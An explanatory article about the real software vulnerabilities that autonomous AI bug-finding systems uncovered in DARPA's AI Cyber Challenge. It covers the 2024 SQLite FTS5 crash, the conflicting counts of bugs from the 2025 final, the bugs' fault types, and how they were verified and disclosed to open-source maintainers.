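# Real vulnerabilities found in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge and their disclosure to maintainers

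## How the contest worked, and the real SQLite bug found in the 2024 semifinal

The AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) was a US government competition held from 2023 to 2025. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research agency, ran it with the health research agency ARPA-H. Each team built a cyber reasoning system (CRS), a program that finds, proves and patches software vulnerabilities without human help. These systems relied heavily on large language models, and Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI gave the teams credits to use their models.

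The semifinal, in August 2024, cut 42 teams to seven, according to *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), an analysis co-written by members of the winning team. Each of the seven received $2 million. In the final, their systems worked unattended for about 143 hours on 53 challenge projects. DARPA announced in August 2025 that Team Atlanta, a group of current and former Georgia Tech students, had won.

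A challenge project is a copy of a real open-source project, usually with bugs added by the organizers. For the semifinal, DARPA (2024) used the automation server Jenkins, the Linux kernel, the web server Nginx, the database engine SQLite and the text-extraction tool Apache Tika. Every project came with one or more harnesses, small programs that feed test data into one part of the code. To score, a system had to submit a proof of vulnerability (PoV), data that reproducibly makes the program fail when a harness passes it in. A sanitizer, a checking tool built into a test version of the program, confirmed the fault. DARPA's *AIxCC Semifinal Competition (ASC) Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2024) also required each submission to name the sanitizer that would detect the bug and the code change that had introduced it.

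A crash doesn't show whether the organizers planted the bug that caused it. Most of the code in a challenge project is the project's own, and the harness runs both that code and the code the organizers added, so a system searching for crashes will also find some real bugs. These real bugs, or zero-days, are faults in the project's own code that the organizers had not planted and that nobody was thought to know about. (The term "zero-day" does not indicate severity.) The organizers expected such finds, and in the semifinal a real bug earned the same points as a planted one. In the final, DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) allowed real bugs to score whenever a system could demonstrate a crash through a harness. Systems found 18 real bugs in the final by DARPA's first count and 25 by Zhang and colleagues' count. In the semifinal, they found one real bug and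 22 planted bugs, and patched 15 of the planted ones.

It is less clear whether the SQLite bug earned any points. Team Atlanta wrote in a footnote to *Autonomously Uncovering and Fixing a Hidden Vulnerability in SQLite3* that previously unknown bugs did not count, which appears to contradict the semifinal guide. The guide's rule on scope may explain the discrepancy. Each project came as a code history with one large initial commit (a recorded set of changes), followed by smaller commits that the organizers had written or adapted. Only bugs in the later commits were in scope. If the SQLite bug was in the initial commit, it was ineligible and both statements could be true, but this is an inference from the rules.

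### A missing value in a list of pairs

SQLite is a small database engine that programmers embed in other software. DARPA says it runs in billions of devices and applications. Team Atlanta did not know that SQLite would be among the challenge projects. The team had designed its CRS, Atlantis, to imitate how experienced security researchers audit a code repository. Language-model agents examine the code using prompts that describe team members' own auditing habits, and conventional program analysis helps the agents decide what to pursue. The team gave no further detail about the method and did not say whether a language model or a fuzzer (a tool that runs a program on many generated inputs to find ones that make it fail) produced the input that crashed SQLite. Hanqing Zhao, a doctoral student on the team, told Georgia Tech that the find was "entirely autonomous, without any human intervention".

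The bug was in FTS5, SQLite's full-text search module. Before text can be searched, a tokenizer must split it into searchable pieces. The trigram tokenizer treats every run of three consecutive characters as a piece, which lets users search for fragments of words. Each of its options consists of a name followed by a value. One option, for example, controls whether searches are case-sensitive.

The setup code read the list of options two entries at a time, taking the first as a name and the second as its value, without checking that the second existed. If the list had an odd number of entries, the last name had no value, and the code read the slot just past the end of the list, a mistake known as an off-by-one error.

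SQLite had reserved a block of memory larger than the list needed and filled it with zeros, so the stray read stayed inside SQLite's own memory and returned a zero. In C, a pointer with the value zero is a null pointer, which points at nothing. The code used the zero as the address of the option's value and tried to read the first character there (a null-pointer dereference), which crashed the program.

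The actual mistake is the unchecked assumption that options always arrive in pairs, but the crash appears slightly later, at the null pointer. This makes the small bug a fair test of a patch, because a patch that only checks for the null pointer would stop the crash but leave the out-of-range read in place.

### The machine's patch and the maintainers' fix

Atlantis's patch removed both the crash and the stray read. Before reading a value, the patched code checks whether the list has another entry. If it doesn't, the code substitutes a null pointer and then rejects it with an ordinary error message. Team Atlanta held that a perfect patch must account for the arguments coming in pairs and check that their number is even. Atlantis did not write that check, but its patch catches the same error, because the loop consumes entries two at a time and a name lacks a value only when the number of entries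 is odd. Building the program and generating, refining and validating the patch took about 15 minutes.

The team also asked two general-purpose models to patch the bug, using a single plain prompt that contained the crash logs, the crashing inputs and the faulty function. Claude 3.5 Sonnet added only the null test. GPT-4o also added a bounds test, but placed it after the line that reads the slot. In the diff that Team Atlanta published, the test comes before both of the tokenizer's options, although the team faulted GPT-4o's patch for protecting only one. Neither model had to find the faulty function, and finding it is a good part of the work in real use.

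AIxCC Reporting (2024), an account belonging to the organizers, reported the crash on SQLite's user forum on 6 August 2024 in a post titled *Crash in FTS5 Module*. DARPA (2025) later credited the team with the disclosure, but the post was written on behalf of the people "running the AIxCC competition". It included two ways to reproduce the crash, a correct diagnosis and a suggested repair, but not Atlantis's patch. The suggested repair was to check at the start that the number of arguments is even, as two sibling tokenizers already did.

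The report, including the crashing inputs, was public as soon as it was posted, whereas in coordinated disclosure the finder usually tells the maintainers privately and withholds details until a fix is out or a deadline passes. Public reports were not unusual for SQLite. DARPA described this one as following the project's bug reporting guidelines, and SQLite's own records link several other bugs to forum posts. Public reporting would have been a much worse idea if the bug had been seriously useful to attackers.

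SQLite's lead developer, D. Richard Hipp, committed a fix the same evening, about 75 minutes after the post if the forum's timestamps, like the commit's, are in UTC. The fix stops the loop before a final unpaired argument and returns an error after the loop if any argument is left over. Hipp made the same change in the two sibling tokenizers, which didn't need it because both already rejected an odd number of arguments. Team Atlanta concluded that human developers remember where else in their code a mistake might recur, and that human patches are not perfect either. The maintainers later removed the unneeded checks and adopted the repair that the organizers' post had proposed, a test at the top of the trigram function for an even number of arguments.

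The maintainers wrote their own fix. The version that reached users, in Debian's copy of the SQLite 3.46.1 source file *fts5_tokenize.c*, has Hipp's altered loop with one small extra condition and none of Atlantis's code. The maintainers also added a regression test to check that the bug does not return. In Debian's *fts5tokenizer2.test*, it is dated 6 August 2024 and links to the forum post. By 14 August, a forum user could point to the finished release. As far as the public thread shows, nobody offered the AI's patch to the maintainers, so they never had the chance to accept or reject it.

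### What the crash lets an attacker do

A null-pointer crash stops the program, so an attacker who can trigger it at will can keep a service from working, an attack called denial of service. The attacker cannot use the crash to steal data or run code because they do not control what the program reads or writes. The stray read before the crash was also useless to an attacker, since it returned only a zero.

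To cause even a denial of service, an attacker has to get SQLite to execute a database command of the attacker's choosing. Most applications write their own commands, and an outsider can insert one only through a separate flaw, an SQL injection, which is far more serious than this bug. SQLite's developers argue more generally, on their page about CVEs (entries in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities), that someone who can already run arbitrary commands can tie up the processor, memory and disk with legal ones, so a crash gives that person no new power. They make an exception for the browsers Chrome and Safari, which let web pages run SQL inside a sandbox, an environment that limits the damage such code can do.

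SQLite's developers are not neutral here, because they have a long-standing quarrel with people who file exaggerated reports against their code. But their reasoning about this bug holds, and Team Atlanta conceded that human researchers might call the find trivial. The developers' table of recent CVEs, last updated in August 2026, has no entry for it. The table does list a similar bug from 2020, a null-pointer read in the older search module FTS3, with denial of service as the consequence. Whether a crash of this kind has a CVE number is evidently a poor guide to how serious it is, since that depends a good deal on whether someone files for one.

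SQLite's maintainers still take crashes seriously. *Defense Against Dark Arts*, the project's advice on handling hostile input, says that the engine should never crash on any input, however malicious, and classes every such malfunction as a serious bug. A crash is a quality defect that deserves a prompt fix, whether or not it helps an attacker. The contest's scoring could not distinguish crashes that help an attacker from those that don't, because it depended on whether a sanitizer fired and did not measure what an attacker would gain.

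The bug was notable mainly because an unattended system found it in SQLite, where extensive fuzzing by the developers had not turned it up.

### Big Sleep and the claim of a first

On 1 November 2024, Google's vulnerability research team, Project Zero, announced that Big Sleep, an AI agent it had built with Google DeepMind, had found a vulnerability in SQLite. The team said Team Atlanta's null-pointer bug had inspired it to test Big Sleep on SQLite, to see whether the agent could find a more serious bug.

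Big Sleep found a stack buffer underflow, a fault in which a program writes to memory just before the start of a temporary storage area. One of SQLite's functions used a column number to choose a slot in a small array. Other parts of SQLite use −1 as a special marker in place of a column number, and this function did not allow for it. The marker produced a negative slot number, so the function wrote to memory before the array and overwrote part of a pointer that the program was about to use. An attacker who can corrupt a pointer may be able to control what the program does next, so Big Sleep's team judged the fault likely to be exploitable. Atlantis's bug gave an attacker no such opportunity. Big Sleep's team reported the fault in early October, and SQLite's developers fixed it the same day, before it had reached any official release.

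Big Sleep found the more serious bug, but the two systems had different tasks, so this result alone does not show that it was better than Atlantis at finding bugs. Google's researchers chose SQLite as Big Sleep's target, collected recent changes to its code, and discarded the trivial ones. They had the agent, running on Gemini 1.5 Pro, review each remaining change and search the current code for related problems that might remain unfixed. They argued that this task suits language models better than an open-ended search because it starts from a concrete suspicion. Atlantis had to find bugs in five projects and write patches, with no advance notice that SQLite was one of them and nobody to adjust its prompts during the run.

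The researchers also checked whether ordinary fuzzing would have caught the bug. They ran the fuzzer AFL for 150 CPU-hours, with the relevant keywords among its starting inputs, and it found nothing. They did not treat this as strong evidence against fuzzing. AFL is poorly suited to text formats such as SQL, and the harnesses that normally test SQLite either left out the affected feature or contained an older version of the function. The researchers thought a fuzzer built for the specific target would probably be at least as effective as Big Sleep.

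They worded their claim to be first just as carefully, saying they believed nobody had yet publicly shown an AI agent finding a new, exploitable memory-safety flaw in widely used software. The word "exploitable" excludes Atlantis's crash, but it is less clear that the wording excludes a bug that had come up eleven weeks earlier on oss-security, a public mailing list about open-source security.

David A. Wheeler started the thread there with *AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) semi-final results from DEF CON 32 (2024)* (Wheeler, 2024), which described the semifinal and the SQLite bug. He disclosed that he worked for the Open Source Security Foundation and had been supporting DARPA on the contest. The next day Alfredo Ortega (2024) replied that almost six months earlier he had used a language model, Mistral-Medium, to find a real bug in the kernel of the operating system OpenBSD. The bug was a heap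 overflow, a write past the end of a reserved block of memory. Ortega had run the model with what he called a "simple tool", which he had released as open source.

A heap overflow in a kernel is a memory-safety flaw, and usually more serious than a null-pointer crash in a database engine. Google's claim therefore holds only if Ortega's tool was too simple to count as an agent or the overflow he found was not exploitable. His message did not say whether it was. Either way, the bug found in the contest was not the first real one found with a language model. Atlantis's contribution was to find, prove and repair a bug with no person involved.

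Wheeler called Ortega's example "even more evidence that LLMs can find at least some vulnerabilities". He added that the semifinal systems had found and fixed many of the planted bugs in Nginx but had struggled with the vastly larger Linux kernel. He thought finding and fixing only some problems automatically would still be a big win, "especially if false reports are rare".

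## The real bugs found in the 2025 final

The systems found one real bug in the semifinal and far more in the final, but published totals for the final differ. DARPA reported 18, Zhang and colleagues reported 25, and the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund (OSTIF), a nonprofit that arranges security work for open-source projects, reported 27 in 2026.

### Three counts

DARPA's announcement of the winner, *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), reported 18 bugs, six in C code and 12 in Java. The project's maintainers had found and fixed one of the C bugs in parallel. Program manager Andrew Carney's slides for the event, *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, place that bug in systemd, which starts and manages services on most Linux machines. They label it a "replay", the organizers' word for a repeat of an earlier bug. So at most 17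 of the 18 bugs were new to the maintainers.

The figure was provisional. In the slides, Carney promised more information once disclosure was complete, and DARPA later corrected another figure from the same day, the number of planted bugs, from 70 to 63.

Zhang and colleagues used the organizers' competition database to count 25 distinct real bugs in ten projects, 10 of them in C and 15 in Java. That is four more in C and three more in Java than DARPA had reported, and neither source explains the increase. Staff of Kudu Dynamics, which organized the contest with DARPA, were among the paper's co-authors and checked its statistics against the data.

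The number of planted bugs found stayed at 54, so the organizers do not seem to have reclassified seven planted bugs as real, even though the increase of seven equals the cut in the number of planted bugs. A slightly better guess is that DARPA's count leaves out four of the ten C bugs, which are signed integer overflows and are reported by a separate sanitizer. Without them the C total would match DARPA's six, but with numbers this small, that could easily be chance.

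Some of the difference may also come from how crashes were grouped into bugs. One mistake can crash a program in several places, and two different mistakes can produce almost identical crash reports. For one challenge, the organizers planted five overflows in a single function, differing only by line number, and some systems failed to tell them apart. People counting real bugs face the same problem and have no list of planted bugs to check against.

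In *Hack to the Future*, OSTIF's account of the disclosure work, Helen Woeste used a different measure. She reported 27 candidate issues, all of which engineers reproduced, including some that the projects had already fixed or did not regard as security problems. Including these issues doesn't explain why her total is two higher than that of Zhang and colleagues, who did not exclude bugs on those grounds either.

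Woeste's list of six affected projects (curl, shadowsocks-libev, healthcare-data-harmonization, HertzBeat, little-cms and mongoose) is also hard to reconcile with the total. Those six account for only 10 of the 25 bugs in Zhang and colleagues' list. Woeste's list omits PDFBox (nine bugs), POI (four), systemd (one) and Wireshark (one). Woeste mentions POI separately, as a project whose threat model (its statement of which attacks it defends against) rules out some findings. Woeste may have listed only the projects where something remained to be fixed after checking. That would fit systemd and POI, but Woeste does not say so, and for PDFBox and Wireshark it is only a guess.

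### What kinds of bugs they were

An appendix to the first version of Zhang and colleagues' paper lists the 25 bugs by project and fault type but does not give the faulty functions or the crashing inputs. Disclosure was still under way when they wrote it.

| Project | What it does | Language | Real bugs | Fault types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDFBox | Reads and writes PDF files | Java | 9 | 6 stack overflows, 2 out of memory, 1 class not found |
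| POI | Reads and writes Microsoft Office files | Java | 4 | 3 out of memory, 1 stack overflow |
| HertzBeat | Monitors computer systems and sends alerts | Java | 1 | Out of memory |
| healthcare-data-harmonization | Converts health records between formats | Java | 1 | Stack overflow |
| curl | Transfers data over networks | C | 3 | Heap buffer overflow, abort, segmentation fault |
| shadowsocks-libev | Relays internet traffic in encrypted form | C | 3 | 3 signed integer overflows |
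| little-cms | Converts colors between devices | C | 1 | Signed integer overflow |
| mongoose | Provides a small web server for devices | C | 1 | Memory leak |
| systemd | Starts and manages services on Linux | C | 1 | Abort |
| Wireshark | Analyzes network traffic | C | 1 | Stack buffer overflow |

Fourteen of the 15 Java bugs exhaust a resource. A Java stack overflow happens when function calls nest too deeply, for instance when a function keeps calling itself on a file with thousands of nested elements. The calls fill the stack, the memory that tracks unfinished functions, and Java raises an error. An out-of-memory error happens when the program tries to use more memory than Java allows.

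AIxCC's *Arch Assembly Full*, the organizers' page on one of the POI challenges, describes a common cause of that error. The program reads a length from the file and reserves that much memory without checking whether the length is plausible, so a tiny file can make it reserve gigabytes. Tim Allison, who wrote the challenge, called such mistakes "extremely common" in Microsoft's older file formats. POI's developers had earlier added limits wherever they saw the pattern in their code. The three real out-of-memory bugs in POI may be in places they missed, though the appendix is too brief to confirm it.

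The remaining Java entry, "class not found", means Java could not load code the program needed. This might only reflect how someone built the test version.

The C bugs are more varied. A signed integer overflow occurs when a calculation produces a number too large for the space reserved for it. The C language leaves the result undefined, but in practice it often turns negative, which is dangerous if the program then uses it as a size or a position in memory. An abort occurs when a program stops itself, typically after detecting a state its developers thought impossible. A segmentation fault occurs when the operating system stops a program for trying to access memory it may not use. Using a null pointer, as in the SQLite bug, usually causes this. A memory leak occurs when a program doesn't release memory it no longer needs, so a server that runs for weeks may slowly run out.

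That leaves two bugs that look like memory corruption, the kind attackers most want. In a heap buffer overflow, the type found in curl, the program runs past the end of a reserved block of memory, as in Ortega's OpenBSD bug. Wireshark's stack buffer overflow is the same mistake in the area where functions keep their temporary variables. With either bug, if the program writes past the end, an attacker may be able to take control of it. A stack buffer overflow has little in common with a Java stack overflow, which leaves other data intact.

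Even these two entries need caution, because the sanitizer uses the same labels when a program only reads past the end of a buffer. Zhang and colleagues, for example, call the five planted bugs in shadowsocks-libev heap buffer overflows but classify them all as over-reads. An over-read can crash a program or expose data, but it does not by itself let anyone overwrite memory. The curl segmentation fault could have a similar cause, or it could be a null pointer dereference.

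Counting the leak, 15 of the 25 bugs use up memory or stack space. Only two or three might cause anything worse than a crash, unless one of the integer overflows feeds into a memory access. The planted bugs were much more serious. They included command injection, where an attacker's text runs as a command, and path traversal, where a crafted file name makes a program write outside the folder it should use. The systems found several planted bugs of these kinds, but none of the 25 real bugs were command injection or path traversal.

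The most likely reason is the method of detection. A program that runs out of memory or stack stops on its own, whichever part of the code the harness is testing. A path traversal is detected only if the harness reaches code that opens files and a sanitizer checks for files that should not be opened. The contest could therefore reveal a lot about crashes in file parsers but little about logical flaws in the same projects. HertzBeat is an example. AIxCC's *Apache HertzBeat*, which explains why the organizers chose the project, points to past flaws that let attackers run code or inject database commands, and says unfixed vulnerabilities there "would be catastrophic". The real bug found there, however, was an out-of-memory error.

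### Where the bugs turned up

The organizers planted no bugs in some challenges, so any bugs found there had to be real. Zhang and colleagues write that there were eight such challenges, but their tables list twelve among the 48 they analyzed. They had excluded five others because the organizers supplied no harness for them. The challenges without planted bugs yielded two real ones, one in HertzBeat and one in healthcare-data-harmonization. The network-traffic library nDPI yielded none, although it came with 55 harnesses, more than any other project.

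The other 23 real bugs came from challenges that also contained planted ones. Whether a challenge was a full scan or a delta scan seems to have mattered more than whether it contained planted bugs. In a full scan, a system had 12 hours to search a project's whole codebase. In a delta scan, it had six hours and concentrated on a set of recent changes. Nine of the 16 full scans yielded a total of 19 real bugs. Only two of the 32 delta scans yielded any, with three in curl and three in PDFBox. This is roughly what one would expect if most of the real bugs were in older code.

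Timing may also have affected where real bugs were found. The organizers released the challenges in seven phases, and every real bug except Wireshark's came from the second. Zhang and colleagues found no deliberate order in the phases. But the systems of Trail of Bits and Theori, which finished second and third, stalled after the third and fourth phases, and Lacrosse's had largely stopped by then. Fewer working systems searched the later challenges, so the lack of real bugs found there is only weak evidence that the code was clean.

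Even curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, was puzzled by one of the five challenges based on curl, which the organizers' website listed with "0 vulnerabilities". In *AIxCC curl details* (daniel.haxx.se, 2025), he wondered whether this was an error on the site or a trick question. The challenge was probably one of those meant only for real bugs, since Zhang and colleagues' tables include a curl challenge with no planted bugs.

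The three real curl bugs turned up in a delta scan that also included two planted bugs. AIxCC's *Dictionaries and leap seconds* describes that challenge as deliberately pairing an easy bug with a difficult one. The organizers did not run a full scan of curl in the final because they had already used the project in practice rounds. In October 2025, more than two months after the final, Stenberg was still waiting for details of the teams' scans.

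Stenberg's post also offers a comparison for the total of three. ZeroPath, a company with its own AI bug-finding tool, had recently given curl a list of more than 600 potential issues, some correct and some not. The contest requires a PoV, which excludes most false alarms but also any real bug the harnesses can't reach.

The totals also omit some real bugs that the organizers used as challenge bugs, which are counted among the 63 "planted" ones. The organizers came across a few of these unreported bugs while preparing the final and took others from unreported results of OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for continuously fuzzing open-source software.

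One of them was in a POI developer tool that unpacks older Microsoft files and saves each item under the name given in the file, without checking the name. A malicious file can therefore make the tool write outside the intended folder. According to AIxCC, the organizers found this path traversal by looking for a pattern they already knew from two other projects, then made minor changes to the code so that a harness could reach it. Because the bug was unreported, no language model could have memorized a description of it.

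At least one system produced a working PoV for this bug, which ordinary parallel fuzzing failed to do in Zhang and colleagues' tests. This is arguably a more impressive result than most of the 25, because it required a valid file with a crafted name inside. But during the contest the organizers sent the systems a correct bug report pointing to the flaw, in the format that code-scanning tools use. The organizers had found the bug themselves, so the systems should not be credited with discovering it.

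### Which teams found them

DARPA and Zhang and colleagues both report that all seven teams found at least one real bug. The awards in Carney's slides partly rank the teams but don't include bug counts. Team Atlanta found the most real bugs overall, Theori found the most in Java, and All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain found the first in C. Team Atlanta led even though its system failed silently on every POI challenge, so other teams must have found the four bugs in POI.

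The team All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain reports that its system, FuzzingBrain, found six real bugs. Only FuzzingBrain found two of them, one in C and one in Java, while other teams also found the remaining four. With that much overlap, adding up the teams' totals would give a number well above 25.

The team also says it won a badge for the most PoVs for real bugs in Java challenges, while Carney's slides list Theori as winning the award for the most real Java bugs. Both can be true because a system can submit several PoVs for one bug.

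Lacrosse's central scheduling machine ran out of memory and crashed, and the team finished last with a single PoV that counted. Carney's slides list a real bug for Lacrosse, but Zhang and colleagues describe its output after the crash as more than 1,200 PoVs for one of the organizers' own bugs. Either the real bug came before the crash and is missing from the count of submissions, or the two accounts classify the same bug differently.

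The language models' contribution to these finds is harder to determine. Zhang and colleagues found that the systems could prove 22 bugs that ordinary fuzzing missed, but their comparison used the organizers' 63 bugs, not the 25 real ones. FuzzingBrain's system relied on language models for everything beyond basic parallel fuzzing, and its team does not say which of the two produced its six real bugs. Finding at least one of the real bugs did not require a language model. Woeste reports that OSS-Fuzz had already found it, but the project had not yet fixed it.

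## How the bugs were checked, reported and judged by maintainers

The organizers reported the 2024 SQLite crash in a public forum post. They reported the bugs from the 2025 final to maintainers privately, after an outside security firm had checked each one.

### From crash to report

Kudu Dynamics coordinated the disclosure under DARPA's oversight, according to Zhang and colleagues. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), part of the Linux Foundation, engaged OSTIF to follow up on the bugs. OSTIF chose Ada Logics, a firm with long experience of fuzzing open-source projects and reporting the results. Ada Logics started from a list of potential bugs, which presumably came from Kudu, since Kudu had the contest's data. Woeste writes that the engineers eventually reproduced all 27 candidates, after several rounds of testing and continued meetings with Kudu and the seven teams.

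Ada Logics then reported the confirmed bugs to the maintainers privately. Several reports also included a patch written by one of the systems, for maintainers who wanted a quick fix. By the time Zhang and colleagues wrote the current version of their paper, maintainers had received reports of all the real bugs, but coordination over the unpatched ones continued.

DARPA scheduled the scored round to open on 26 June 2025, so the systems should have produced their crashing inputs by early July. Disclosure was not yet complete when DARPA announced the results on 8 August, and according to Carney's slides, the contest's data would be released in October only if disclosure to maintainers allowed it. Woeste's account is undated but can't be older than April 2026, because it mentions that OpenSSF already hosts OSS-CRS, a framework for running the contest's systems elsewhere. Diecks (2026) announced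 OSS-CRS's move to OpenSSF on 2 April in *From AIxCC to OpenSSF*. Nobody has published when OSTIF joined or when any particular maintainer received a report.

The people running the disclosure reported only bugs that an engineer had reproduced, even though every bug already had a PoV. Woeste explains this second check mainly as a way to avoid trying the patience of open-source maintainers, who receive many low-quality reports. The disclosure team wanted its reports to be recognizably different.

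Someone had to confirm that each crash also occurred in the project's own code, because it had been found in a challenge project, and DARPA's rules allowed the organizers to add features as well as bugs to those copies. Some crashes also depend on how the tester runs the program. Zhang and colleagues describe a planted systemd bug that appears only on the second execution. Some systems threw away valid proofs of vulnerability for it because they had tried each input only once.

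The harness can also cause a crash by calling a function in a way that no real program would. The FuzzingBrain team later built its own checks for this. Before reporting a crash, the team checks whether the harness's logic is correct, whether it calls the library properly and through the right entry point, and whether it crosses a security boundary that an attacker could not.

### What became of the 27

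Woeste explains that some of the reproduced bugs "did not meet a level of security concern". Some projects had changed the faulty code before the engineers got to it. OSS-Fuzz had already found one of the bugs, and others fell outside the project's threat model. Woeste doesn't say how many bugs fell into each group, or how many AI-written patches the maintainers accepted.

Woeste thinks many of the early fixes happened because the AIxCC teams had given their harnesses to the projects before triage (checking whether a reported bug reproduces, is new and matters for security) was finished. Fuzzing with those harnesses then found the same bugs, and the projects fixed them before any report arrived.

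If Woeste is right, this is good evidence that the bugs were real, but it also makes the AI's finds less impressive. Ordinary fuzzing could find these bugs within months once somebody had written a suitable harness, so the projects had probably just lacked the harness. It also means that the secrecy was imperfect, because anyone else with the same harness could have found the bugs.

A second possible explanation, which Woeste doesn't discuss, is the age of the code. Zhang and colleagues list the date of the newest project commit in each challenge. The systems found curl's three real bugs in code from 9 December 2024, more than six months before the final. The systemd code was from 13 December and the Wireshark code from 4 March. Busy projects change a lot in that time, so maintainers may have fixed a few of the bugs before the contest. This could have happened with the systemd bug that the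 maintainers had found in parallel. The explanation is weaker for the Java projects with real bugs, whose newest commits were all from June 2025.

### Whether a crash is a vulnerability

DARPA's rules for the final define a vulnerability as a flaw that "enables a harness-reachable crash". Two of the affected projects define the word differently, and their definitions exclude about half of the 25 bugs on Zhang and colleagues' list.

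One is Apache POI. Woeste quotes its threat model, "Expect any type of Exception when processing documents", and concludes that findings of this kind are non-issues there. An exception is Java's signal that something has gone wrong, which the calling program can catch before carrying on. Java treats running out of memory or stack as an "error" and keeps the class name "Exception" for other failures. All four POI bugs are errors, so the sentence could be read as not covering them. Woeste evidently reads it more broadly, and POI's absence from Woeste's list of affected projects suggests that the people handling the reports did too.

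The PDFBox bugs are easier to classify. Under the policy in Apache PDFBox's *Security*, a malicious PDF exposes a vulnerability if it lets an attacker run code, escape a security boundary or access data that should be off limits. The policy explicitly excludes stack overflows, infinite loops and memory or processor use out of proportion to the file. Eight of the nine PDFBox bugs therefore don't count as vulnerabilities. The ninth, "class not found", almost certainly doesn't either, since it's hard to see how it would let an attacker do any of those things. PDFBox's nine bugs and POI's four make up 13 of the 25. The policy may also explain why PDFBox is missing from Woeste's list.

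PDFBox's policy is undated, but the project has edited the page since the final, as its table of known vulnerabilities includes two from 2026. The policy also refers readers to longer guidance for automated scanners, so PDFBox clearly had machine-generated reports in mind.

Older entries in the same table suggest that PDFBox used to be less strict. In 2018 and 2021 it gave CVE numbers to six denial-of-service bugs, including three that exhausted memory and two infinite loops. By that standard, at least the two out-of-memory bugs from the contest would arguably have qualified for CVEs. If the project adopted the stricter policy after August 2025, the systems found bugs that PDFBox might have called vulnerabilities at the time but would not now.

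The argument for taking such crashes seriously is based on how people use these libraries. If a website uses PDFBox to extract text from any PDF its users upload, an attacker can give it a malicious file without exploiting another flaw, whereas the SQLite crash usually required an SQL injection first. If the file uses up the program's memory, other users' requests may also fail, and the attacker can upload it again as soon as the service restarts.

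One of the organizers' own challenge bugs was in the PDFBox code that reads a certain type of font. Allison writes in *Lemon Aquarium* that the flaw lets "a very small crafted file" make PDFBox reserve two gigabytes of memory. The contest version had a faulty length check, but Allison notes that the real PDFBox code had no check there.

At the results event, Carney used a slide adapted from a remark by the magician Teller to argue more generally that a vulnerability is sometimes just a bug that someone has spent more time on than anyone would reasonably expect. The argument works well for memory corruption in C, where a patient attacker may turn a crash into control of the program. It doesn't apply well to a Java stack overflow, which an attacker can't make worse with extra effort.

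PDFBox's answer to the website example is that applications handling untrusted documents at scale should set their own timeouts and memory limits and run the library in a sandbox. This is reasonable for a library, since some legitimate PDFs are enormous and a service that opens strangers' files needs limits anyway. But it leaves services that don't take these precautions exposed, and a missing length check is easy to add.

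The Java bugs are probably best described as robustness bugs worth fixing, with the out-of-memory ones the most troublesome in practice. PDFBox's developers seem to agree that such bugs are worth fixing. When the team behind FuzzingBrain later sent them three more bugs, at least one of which caused denial of service, they fixed all three.

Neither policy resolves any question about the ten C bugs, two of which looked like memory corruption. None of the real bugs from the final can be traced to a CVE number, a public issue or a particular fix. Outsiders know only each bug's project and fault type, so they can't confidently match it even to a likely-looking fix. The only entries since 2021 in the table that Apache PDFBox publishes are two path traversals in an example program, the second caused by an incomplete fix for the first, and neither resembles a contest bug. Outsiders therefore can't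 check the outcomes that Woeste describes, or find out whether curl's heap buffer overflow was a dangerous write or only a read.

### What curl's lead developer made of it

The maintainers' judgments of the real bugs are missing too. OSTIF asked the projects about their experience as contest targets and about the disclosure, but Woeste doesn't report their answers. The closest public account is Daniel Stenberg's October 2025 post about curl, but it mostly concerns the planted bugs.

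Stenberg was not impressed by the flaws the organizers had added to curl, which he called "rather straight forward" on daniel.haxx.se. Three were nearly identical. In each, the organizers had added support for an invented network protocol, with a null-pointer mistake in the new code. Another flaw copied part of a server's response into a 64-byte buffer without checking its length. Stenberg suspected that many current tools would find such flaws, and thought future competitions needed "to up their game". He also said he had not looked much at the challenges based on other projects, which might have been harder. Someone later told him that the general idea had been to put back flaws from old CVEs, and he didn't know why the organizers had not done this for curl.

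Two of those three null-pointer bugs were not proved by any of the seven systems in the contest, according to Zhang and colleagues. To reach the faulty line, an input had to pass through steps such as bit-shifting or AES encryption, and the language models kept getting the calculations wrong. Stenberg was probably right that the mistakes were easy to spot in the source code, but the systems also had to construct an input that triggered them, which was much harder. A tool that only had to point at suspicious lines would have done better on these two bugs.

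Two months after DARPA announced the results, Stenberg said he was still waiting for details of some scans. His remark does not prove that curl had yet to receive its reports, because he was talking about the teams' reports, which are separate from the official disclosure, and he could hardly have discussed a private report about a real bug on his blog. Still, Stenberg, one of the best-known maintainers in the contest, had to work out what had happened to his project from what he called "(partial) information" on the organizers' website.

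### The same systems on other projects

After the contest, several teams ran their systems on projects they chose themselves and dealt with maintainers directly. These campaigns provide confirmation rates, which the contest lacks.

The largest documented disclosure effort is FuzzingBrain's. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the team reported 62 vulnerabilities in 26 projects. Maintainers confirmed 43 (69%) and fixed 36 (58%). The team chose widely used programs that read untrusted data, used language models to write new harnesses, and typically fuzzed each target for at least 20 hours. Each report contained a minimal crashing input and an explanation of the cause, and often included a proposed patch.

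Team Atlanta's results look similar. Diecks reports 25 vulnerabilities in 16 projects, including the programming language PHP and the boot loader U-Boot. Woeste adds that the projects had fixed nine and confirmed another eight, bringing the confirmed total to 17 (68%). The 36% fix rate is well below FuzzingBrain's, but eight more fixes were in progress. A third finalist, 42-b3yond-6ug, found 12 bugs in the Linux kernel and related components and ten in other software. Woeste gives no confirmation rate for these.

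These rates aren't comparable to the contest's 27 out of 27, which counts bugs that Ada Logics could reproduce, while the later rates count bugs that a project's own developers accepted. The unconfirmed third also aren't mostly false alarms. The FuzzingBrain team puts its false-positive rate below 5%, and some maintainers were slow. All three bugs in the data format Apache Avro were fixed within days, while none of the five in BlueZ, the Linux Bluetooth software, had been fixed.

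FuzzingBrain's total, like DARPA's, includes confirmed bugs that may not be vulnerabilities. It counts the three PDFBox bugs, at least some of which wouldn't qualify as vulnerabilities under PDFBox's policy. Judging by their names, two of the six bugs in the printing system CUPS appear to be in fuzzing harnesses rather than in CUPS itself. The team itself rated 22 of its finds high or critical.

Some later finds go beyond anything on the contest's list. One is a flaw in curl that could let a program reuse a network connection with the wrong login. The team rated it medium severity, and curl has fixed it. No sanitizer would report it, because nothing crashes. Michael Brown of Trail of Bits told Cybersecurity Dive that AI has been particularly useful for logic bugs like this. The teams also had to change their systems for this work, for example to write reports that are easy to read.

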